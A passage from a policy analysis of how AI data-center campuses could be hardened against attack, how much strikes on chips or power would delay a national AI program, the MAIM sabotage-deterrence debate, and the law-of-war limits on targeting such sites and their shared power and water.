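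The central program could become a weakness shared by all the sites. However, it runs on ordinary processors and is divided into several parts, so an owner could cheaply keep a standby copy at another site. If a company with a standby copy divided a run equally between five sites and lost one, it could continue at about four fifths of its earlier speed without waiting for repairs.

### The case against hardening

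Critics of physical protection argue that an attacker can adapt faster than a builder. Kudrytskyi told Business Censor that Russia launched about 400 drones at energy sites during the whole winter of 2022–23, and as many in a night by late 2025. Nahornyak says Russia has since shifted its attacks to transformers that lack concrete shelters. Shelters may still be worth having if they make attacks more expensive, but part of the damage moves elsewhere. Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government (*Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, 2026) that a data center can do little to protect itself against a bomb from a fighter jet.

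Construction can also take too long. *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (Dunina, 2026) reports that none of the 26 shelters planned in one Ukrainian region was finished by November 2026, although the government had set aside 1.8 billion hryvnias and moved the deadline three times. Work had started before the designs were complete, and Ukraine's General Staff found that some designs did not account for drones. NV reports that the price of one shelter project rose from 88 million to 420 million hryvnias. But another region had its protection more than 80 percent ready after 18 months, at a cost of almost 4 billion hryvnias (DSnews, *На Запоріжжі першими в Україні будують підземний захист трансформаторів*, 2026). Investigators suspect corruption in some of the Ukrainian projects, so they are a poor guide to how long a competent private builder would need.

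For an AI company, a delay in opening a campus could cost more than building protective structures. If the chips are already bought, opening a gigawatt campus a month late costs about $600 million, 14 times the estimated price of sheltering its transformers. Even Level III protection for five substations, at Ukrainian prices of about $100 million each, would cost less than a month's delay. A company could probably afford Level III protection, which Ukraine could not, but it would have to wait for a kind of structure that Ukraine has never finished.

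Some Ukrainian engineers and companies put more emphasis on repair. In Kurylenko's *Повністю захистити ЛЕП неможливо* (2026), the grid engineer Ivan Hryhoruk argues that power lines can't be completely protected and that Ukraine should build a grid that recovers easily. DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, concentrates on restoring its thermal power plants quickly, because one of its directors thinks only air defence can protect them from missiles. The head of the agency that builds shelters estimates that enclosing one large plant would take about five years and cost tens of billions of hryvnias.

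A gigawatt campus is more like a power plant than a single transformer, because its halls and cooling equipment cover a large area and much of the cooling has to stay in the open. Sheltering the main transformers makes sense because they are few, compact and slow to replace, but armouring 190 chillers makes much less sense when an owner can spread them over five blocks and order new ones within a year.

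Spares and separate blocks also help after accidents, which makes them easier to justify than bunkers. But they help only if staff can use them under pressure, and Bloomberg Government reports that companies have had few real opportunities to practise switching from one data center to another. An owner could rehearse by shutting down one block at a time while its neighbours supply power and the training run continues without it. If a 200-megawatt block provides $4 million of computing a day, a four-hour test would cost less than $700,000 in lost computing.

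## Disabling a campus or destroying its chips

A campus that loses all its chips can recover sooner than one that loses all its main transformers. By the earlier estimates, replacing the racks takes 11 to 15 months, while a campus without spare transformers could be down for 32 months. Losing the chips is still more expensive, because the racks for a gigawatt cost about $30 billion. Five main transformers would cost no more than about $35 million at the prices Ukraine's donors have paid, and 32 months of downtime at $20 million a day would cost the owner another $19 billion.

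A government is likely to care more about the total computing available to its AI program than about any one site. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead. If so, the months lost to an attack may matter more to a country than the money.

### Whether power or chips are scarcer

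Chips need power and cooling, so a country's computing is limited by its supply of working chips or of halls that can run them, whichever is smaller. If a campus loses its substation, the owner can move the surviving racks to halls that don't have chips yet, and if it loses only its chips, the owner can install new ones in the same halls. The table shows two hypothetical countries that each run 10 gigawatts of AI computing, after they have moved chips to halls with room for them.

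| Country | Computing before | After losing 1 GW of halls | After losing 1 GW of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarcer (10 GW of chips, 12 GW of halls) | 10 GW | 10 GW | 9 GW |
| Power is scarcer (12 GW of chips, 10 GW of halls) | 10 GW | 9 GW | 10 GW |

Data-center power and AI chips were both scarce in the United States in 2026. Grid work and gas turbine deliveries took years, some finished buildings had no power, and a memory shortage limited how many chips Nvidia could sell.

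Prices suggest that chips were the tighter constraint late in the year. The price of a common memory chip rose more than fivefold in eleven months, while gas turbines became about 50 percent more expensive. Waiting times suggest the opposite, since a large order of racks takes 8 to 12 months and a main transformer takes more than two years. Neither comparison is conclusive, and the answer could differ between two companies in the same state if one has spare halls and the other has spare chips.

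China and Russia can't freely buy advanced chips, so they would probably find destroyed chips harder to replace than power equipment. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will concentrate its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one of its companies can keep up with American ones. A single campus would then hold a larger share of the country's best hardware, so losing it would do more damage to the national program.

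### How far a national program falls behind

For a temporary outage, the loss is simple to calculate:

**computing lost = share disabled × length of outage**

If a country loses a fifth of its capacity for 32 months, it loses 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 months of national output at the pre-attack rate. If crews use spare transformers to restore that capacity in three months, the country loses 0.6 months of output.

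Those 6.4 months matter less if the country is building quickly. The power capacity of the largest AI site has been growing about 2.3-fold a year, and newer chips do more with the same power, so threefold yearly growth in computing is a plausible assumption. At that rate, the country had planned to do as much computing over the 32 months as it would in about 194 months at its original rate. It loses about 3 percent of that, although the outage could still bankrupt the campus's owner.

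If the chips are gone for good, a different formula gives the delay. Suppose a country loses a share *f* of its capacity, and what remains grows *g*-fold a year. It is back at its old level after *t* years, when (1 − *f*) × *g*ᵗ = 1, so:

**delay in years = ln(1/(1 − f)) ÷ ln g**

If computing capacity triples each year, losing half of it causes a delay of 0.693 ÷ 1.099 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. The table gives the delay in months for other cases.

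| Share lost | 1.5-fold growth | Twofold growth | Threefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 20.5 | 12 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 68 | 40 | 25 |

Even a 90 percent loss sets computing capacity back only about two years if it triples annually, because two years of growth multiplies what remains by nine. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a roughly consistent estimate, equating a tenfold lead in computing with one to two years.

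The formula assumes that growth depends on what survived. That might be true if companies pay for new chips with income from old ones, or if investors lose confidence after an attack. But chip factories don't need the destroyed chips to make new ones. If they deliver everything they had planned, the country that lost half its capacity is back at its old level after 4.4 months instead of 7.6. It also reaches its later goals almost on time. If it had planned to have nine times its original capacity in two years, it would get there less than three weeks late. The true delay probably lies between the two estimates and depends heavily on whether the attack also damaged the chip supply.

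### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that countries would attack each other's AI projects. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argues that a country with sole control of it could dominate its rivals, so those rivals would sabotage the project rather than let it succeed. According to the paper, each country knows this and therefore has a reason to hold back from seeking sole control. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

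They describe a series of escalating steps, from spying and covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks as a last resort. Data centers and the power plants that supply them are targets at the same step. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also reads the argument as covering strikes on both computing and energy infrastructure. The strategy therefore doesn't depend on whether an attacker disables a campus or destroys it, although the consequences for the victim would differ.

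MAIM needs each side to see what the other is building and to be able to stop it, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. Most of the criticism concerns these two conditions. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker in several ways:

- A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so it is unclear which advance should trigger an attack.
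- A rival may misjudge how capable a system is, or may not know that a hidden project exists.
- Sabotage may fail, and a country can rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere.
- The threat may not be believable, because the attacker would risk retaliation and possibly nuclear war.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, also object that a country loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked. It might as well keep going and hope that the attack never comes or doesn't work.

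Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the nuclear comparison is misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it finishes, so it doesn't require a surviving arsenal or proof of who carried out the sabotage. Their proposed trigger is an "intelligence recursion", AI research that runs without human researchers. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks this could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are for months to years.

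They also answer Rehman and colleagues by arguing that a threat can be useful without stopping a project if it pushes the developer towards safer methods or into spending money on protection. This is reasonable for a cautious rival, but less convincing for a government that believes its survival depends on finishing first, which is also the kind of government MAIM most needs to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting AI sites in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because deterrence depends on the sites remaining vulnerable. They also think large data centers give off too much heat to put underground easily. Spare transformers, separate blocks and shelters protect a campus against fires and storms, but they also make it harder to disable, which weakens MAIM. Companies seem unlikely to leave out a $7 million spare for the sake of strategic stability,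 and rivals seem unlikely to treat one as aggression.

Protecting AI projects against sabotage could also make missile strikes more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if the projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States concentrate on withstanding whatever happens, in part by making its AI industry more resilient. Under either approach, a campus that recovers quickly benefits everyone. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) doubts that human-level AI would automatically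 bring dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. It nevertheless recommends that Washington rehearse when and how to intervene against a Chinese project to build such AI.

### A model of destroyed computing

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI?* tries to estimate how much physical attacks would delay a national AI program. Its model sets a target for the computing needed to train a very advanced AI system, then forecasts how much computing the United States and China will have. It next estimates how quickly software improves, which depends on computing because researchers need chips for their experiments. Finally, it removes some of a country's chips and calculates how much later that country reaches the target.

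The target is measured in "effective" computing, which counts better software as well as more chips. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given result, each existing chip can do the work of two. A country that loses chips in an attack keeps all its earlier software progress.

The model compares attacks of increasing scope:

| Scenario | What the country loses | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
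| Minimal, data centers | 50–90% of existing computing, once | Very little delay, because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones |
| Minimal, supply chain | Most production of new chips | A peak delay almost ten times as long, but only if it happens early |
| Medium | Both of the above | A similar peak, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Maximal | Both, plus 90% of new computing every month | The longest delays |

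The delays range from roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario. Destroying data centers alone has a small effect, which is consistent with the calculation above in which the factories keep delivering as planned. Attacks on production are most effective years before superintelligence, when a government would have the least evidence that it faced a serious threat.

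The attacked country can also pool its surviving chips. Companies normally divide their computing among many products and customers, and the model assumes that the leading AI company uses 37 percent of its best computing to serve users. After an attack, the government could give that company 90 percent of all surviving computing and have it do only research. In the model, this nearly cancels out the attack's effect in the medium scenario.

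Suppose the leading company has 25 percent of the country's computing and an attack destroys half of the total. If the company then gets 90 percent of what remains, it has 45 percent of the original total, almost twice what it had before. An attacker could thus speed up the project it wanted to slow down, and this happens in the model for some of the weaker attacks.

Pooling would be harder in practice. The chips would vary in type and be spread over many sites, and training one AI model across distant sites is difficult, although newer methods need far less bandwidth. The government would also have to take computing away from banks, hospitals and other businesses during a crisis. In the model, the country keeps building at the planned pace, whatever it costs, but private investors might refuse to pay for new campuses that an enemy could hit again.

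In the model, China has 9 percent of the world's computing power at the time of an attack, so a Chinese attack on the United States would have to hit far more sites than an American attack on China, and China's forces are less able to operate at that distance. Attacking the chip supply would also hurt China, which depends partly on imported chips.

All these estimates count destroyed chips, not disabled sites. If an attack damaged only power and cooling, the chips could be used again after repairs, or sooner if they were moved to another hall, so the delay would usually be shorter than if they had been destroyed. The exception is a country short of power. New chips from an undamaged factory can't be used without a hall to run them in, so damage to many substations could slow growth in a way that a model of lost chips doesn't capture.

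### Is reversible damage less escalatory?

An attacker might hope to limit the risk of war by damaging only a campus's support systems. The chips would survive and the victim could eventually restore the campus, so its government might see less reason to retaliate. This can work only if the damage is reversible, the victim recognises that it is, and the delay is still long enough to deter.

Whether the damage is reversible depends mostly on the victim's spare parts and luck. Crews can restart a tripped chiller in hours, but a campus that has lost its only main transformers may be down for 32 months. By then, new chips perform about 3.5 times as well as the idle ones, so the owner may not want to restart the old chips. An attacker also can't control what follows the initial damage. Water from fire suppression systems damaged equipment at Amazon's Gulf sites, and some of Yandex's customers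 lost data permanently. On a national scale, repairs can fall behind the damage. About 90 percent of Ukraine's thermal power generation had been destroyed by May 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Introduction to IHL Series*.

The victim would find it even harder to judge the attacker's intentions. In the first hours, its government would know that a strategic site was on fire or had gone offline, but not whether the attacker had deliberately spared the chips or missed them. It may also fear that more attacks are coming. Existing policy proposals make no allowance for such restraint, because the response they call for doesn't depend on which equipment failed. CSIS wants the United States to treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country, and to answer the first one with decisive force. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture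 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

Covert sabotage might provoke less anger because the victim may not know whom to blame. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories in which cyber intrusions degrade a rival's computing and leave less evidence of who acted than a physical strike does. However, a government that mistakes sabotage for a breakdown receives no warning from it, and the mistake would be easy to make because ordinary cooling failures stopped several data centers in 2025 and 2026. A government that expected sabotage might also blame a rival for an accident, which is more dangerous. The fear of sabotage can deter without attribution, as Hendrycks and Khoja rightly argue, but a victim can recognise an attack as limited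 only if it knows who attacked and what they wanted.

Reversible damage also causes less delay, which weakens the threat. A country that loses a fifth of its computing for three months loses 0.6 months of output, and few governments would give up a program they considered vital to avoid that. If the outage lasts 32 months, the loss rises to 6.4 months of output, but the victim would hardly regard the damage as temporary. An owner can often ensure the shorter outage by buying spares in advance, so the attacker can't be sure how long a delay it is threatening.

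The argument is strongest when an attack is meant as a signal. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest escalating in steps to show a rival that it has gone too far, and a short outage at one site could serve that purpose if a clear private message came with it. An outage could also matter when two countries are very close in AI capability. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, and a delay of a few months is large relative to that lead. Even then, the attacker would rely on a frightened government to respond calmly.

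### When a campus is a lawful target

The law of war limits what an attacker may damage once an armed conflict exists. The UN Charter separately governs whether a country may use force at all, so a preventive attack on a rival's AI project in peacetime would also have to comply with the Charter. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the main rules on targets. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it, but customary law binds them to largely the same rules, as Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains.

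Article 52(2) allows attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Disabling a campus counts as neutralising it, so an attacker has to meet the same test whether or not the chips survive.

A campus that runs intelligence analysis or targeting software for an army in the conflict would probably qualify as a military objective, but one that only trains a commercial chatbot would not. Just Security adds that past use is not enough. If a campus trained a military model last year but has no current or planned military work, destroying it now gives the attacker no definite military advantage. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt about a site's status must treat it as civilian.

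This is a problem for MAIM, which aims to prevent an advantage that a rival doesn't have yet. The US Department of Defense's manual says an advantage need not be immediate, but it must be concrete rather than speculative. A government would need strong evidence that a particular campus was about to produce something with military uses, and its critics would cite the long record of wrong predictions about AI.

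Many data centers serve soldiers and civilians at once. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* gives the example of Maven, an American military AI system that runs on Amazon's cloud. Lawyers call such sites dual-use, and they disagree about how to count the civilian part:

- The United States and Israel treat an indivisible object as wholly military once any part of it qualifies, so the attacker need not weigh damage to civilian servers in the same building.
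- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must still count the civilian parts when judging whether the harm is excessive, and must try to spare them.

Spare capacity also matters legally. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says an attacker should judge whether a site offers a military advantage without regard to its backups elsewhere. According to Just Security, a site with backups can still be a military objective, but the advantage of hitting it is smaller. That makes the same harm to civilians harder to justify. A campus built in separate blocks might therefore gain some legal as well as practical protection.

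Article 57 requires an attacker to verify that the target is military, take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if that harm is expected to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. In the ICRC's view, an attacker who could cut off the military users through a cyber operation would have to consider doing that before using explosives.

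The law often does not favour damaging support systems over destroying halls full of chips, because civilians may depend on those systems too.

### Neighbours who share the power and water

An attack on a substation that serves both a campus and a town can harm civilians before it stops any of the campus's chips. If a substation that delivers 1,000 megawatts to a campus and another 100 to a town of about 100,000 homes failed, the campus might run on diesel for a day or two, but most of the town would lose power immediately. The North Hyde fire had this effect by accident, when three data centers ran on their generators while thousands of households had no power.

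Long blackouts can kill people. Giorgou and Zeith (2023), legal advisers at the ICRC, describe how losing essential services such as electricity, health care and water harms civilians far from the fighting, often for a long time. *Proportionality and precautions in attack* (2017) finds growing agreement that attackers must count such knock-on effects if they are reasonably foreseeable, though the extent of that duty is less clear. When an army and civilians use the same source of electricity, the ICRC also counts the civilians' share, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace*.

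American practice gives less weight to these effects. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin note that most histories of dual-use targeting begin with the 1991 air strikes on Iraq's electrical infrastructure and bridges. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2024), the US manual now says that power plants are generally important enough to a country's armed forces to qualify as military objectives. It says that deaths from blackouts are mostly too remote for commanders to calculate, and that commanders should mainly consider people affected very soon afterwards, such as patients in a hospital connected directly to the plant.

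The ICRC presumes the opposite, that the parts of an energy system that serve civilians are in principle civilian objects. The Associated Press's *Here's what international law says about striking energy facilities in war* also quotes David Crane, a former war crimes prosecutor, who says an attack on a grid can be legal if it directly affects a valid military target and doesn't cause excessive civilian casualties. Crane thinks Russia's widespread attacks on Ukraine's grid fall far short of that standard.

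Losing a town's online banking for a day would count for much less. Just Security finds general agreement that inconvenience alone doesn't count as relevant harm. A cloud outage that stopped a hospital from treating patients would. Lawyers have not settled whether lost data or broken services count when nobody is physically hurt.

The law protects water more strictly than electricity. A gigawatt campus with cooling towers can evaporate 35 million litres a day, roughly what 110,000 Americans use at home, and it may take that water from the same main as a nearby city. Article 54 protects drinking water installations and supplies from attacks meant to deny civilians the water they need to live. It makes an exception for installations that directly support military action, unless the attack can be expected to leave civilians with so little water that they starve or have to move. An attacker who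 wanted only to stop the cooling would still have to consider the civilians who share the campus's water supply. Article 56 also prohibits attacking a nuclear power station if the attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses.

Defenders must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from attacks on military objectives under their control. Just Security suggests keeping military work in separate data centers, or at least away from health and banking systems. South Korea, for example, has a dedicated military data center. A campus with its own substation and water supply and no close neighbours also puts fewer people at risk, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites partly for this reason. However, attacking a remote site is easier to justify, because there is less civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage.

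Staff are also at risk. Civilians are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. UNIDIR asks whether operating a dual-use data center could count as direct participation, and the question has no settled answer. Engineers would have good reason to want an answer before returning to replace transformers and chillers after an attack.

### Fuel, batteries and coolants

Attacks on support systems may also cause more pollution than attacks on the chips. According to CEOBS, the pollution risks of attacks on data centers are poorly understood, and many of the sites are in populated areas. News coverage of the 2026 attacks focused on lost services, so there are few measurements of pollutants in the air and drinking water nearby.

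Diesel is the largest known hazard. A gigawatt campus with full backup for two days stores about 12 million litres, more than a quarter of what the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled in 1989. Owners normally divide it among many tanks with walls or basins to contain leaks, so one fire or spill would probably involve only part of it. Each large transformer also holds tens of thousands of litres of oil. Fires at bombed oil facilities pollute air, soil and water and can spread toxic smoke across cities, according to Völkerrechtsblog. A fire at a campus could cause the same kinds of damage, but on a smaller scale because a campus holds far less fuel than a refinery.

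The batteries in a UPS that can carry a full gigawatt for five minutes store about 83 megawatt-hours. Burning lithium-ion cells release toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride, and can reignite after the fire appears to be out. If the batteries are in the racks, an attack that spares the support systems could still start a fire in the chip halls.

Coolant leaks are usually less dangerous. The main additives are ethylene glycol, which is poisonous to people and animals, and propylene glycol, which is much less toxic. Either can use up the oxygen in a stream as it breaks down. Chillers also contain refrigerants. Many refrigerants are strong greenhouse gases, and some produce toxic fumes in a fire. Water from fire hoses can carry these substances, along with metals from burned electronics, into drains and rivers.

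An attacker has to include foreseeable harm of this kind when judging whether an attack would be excessive. Article 55 also prohibits methods of warfare that can be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment and so endanger people's health or survival. A fire at one campus would rarely reach that threshold, so the ordinary test of excessive harm is more likely to matter, especially where homes stand downwind of the fuel tanks or a town takes its drinking water from a river downstream of the site.
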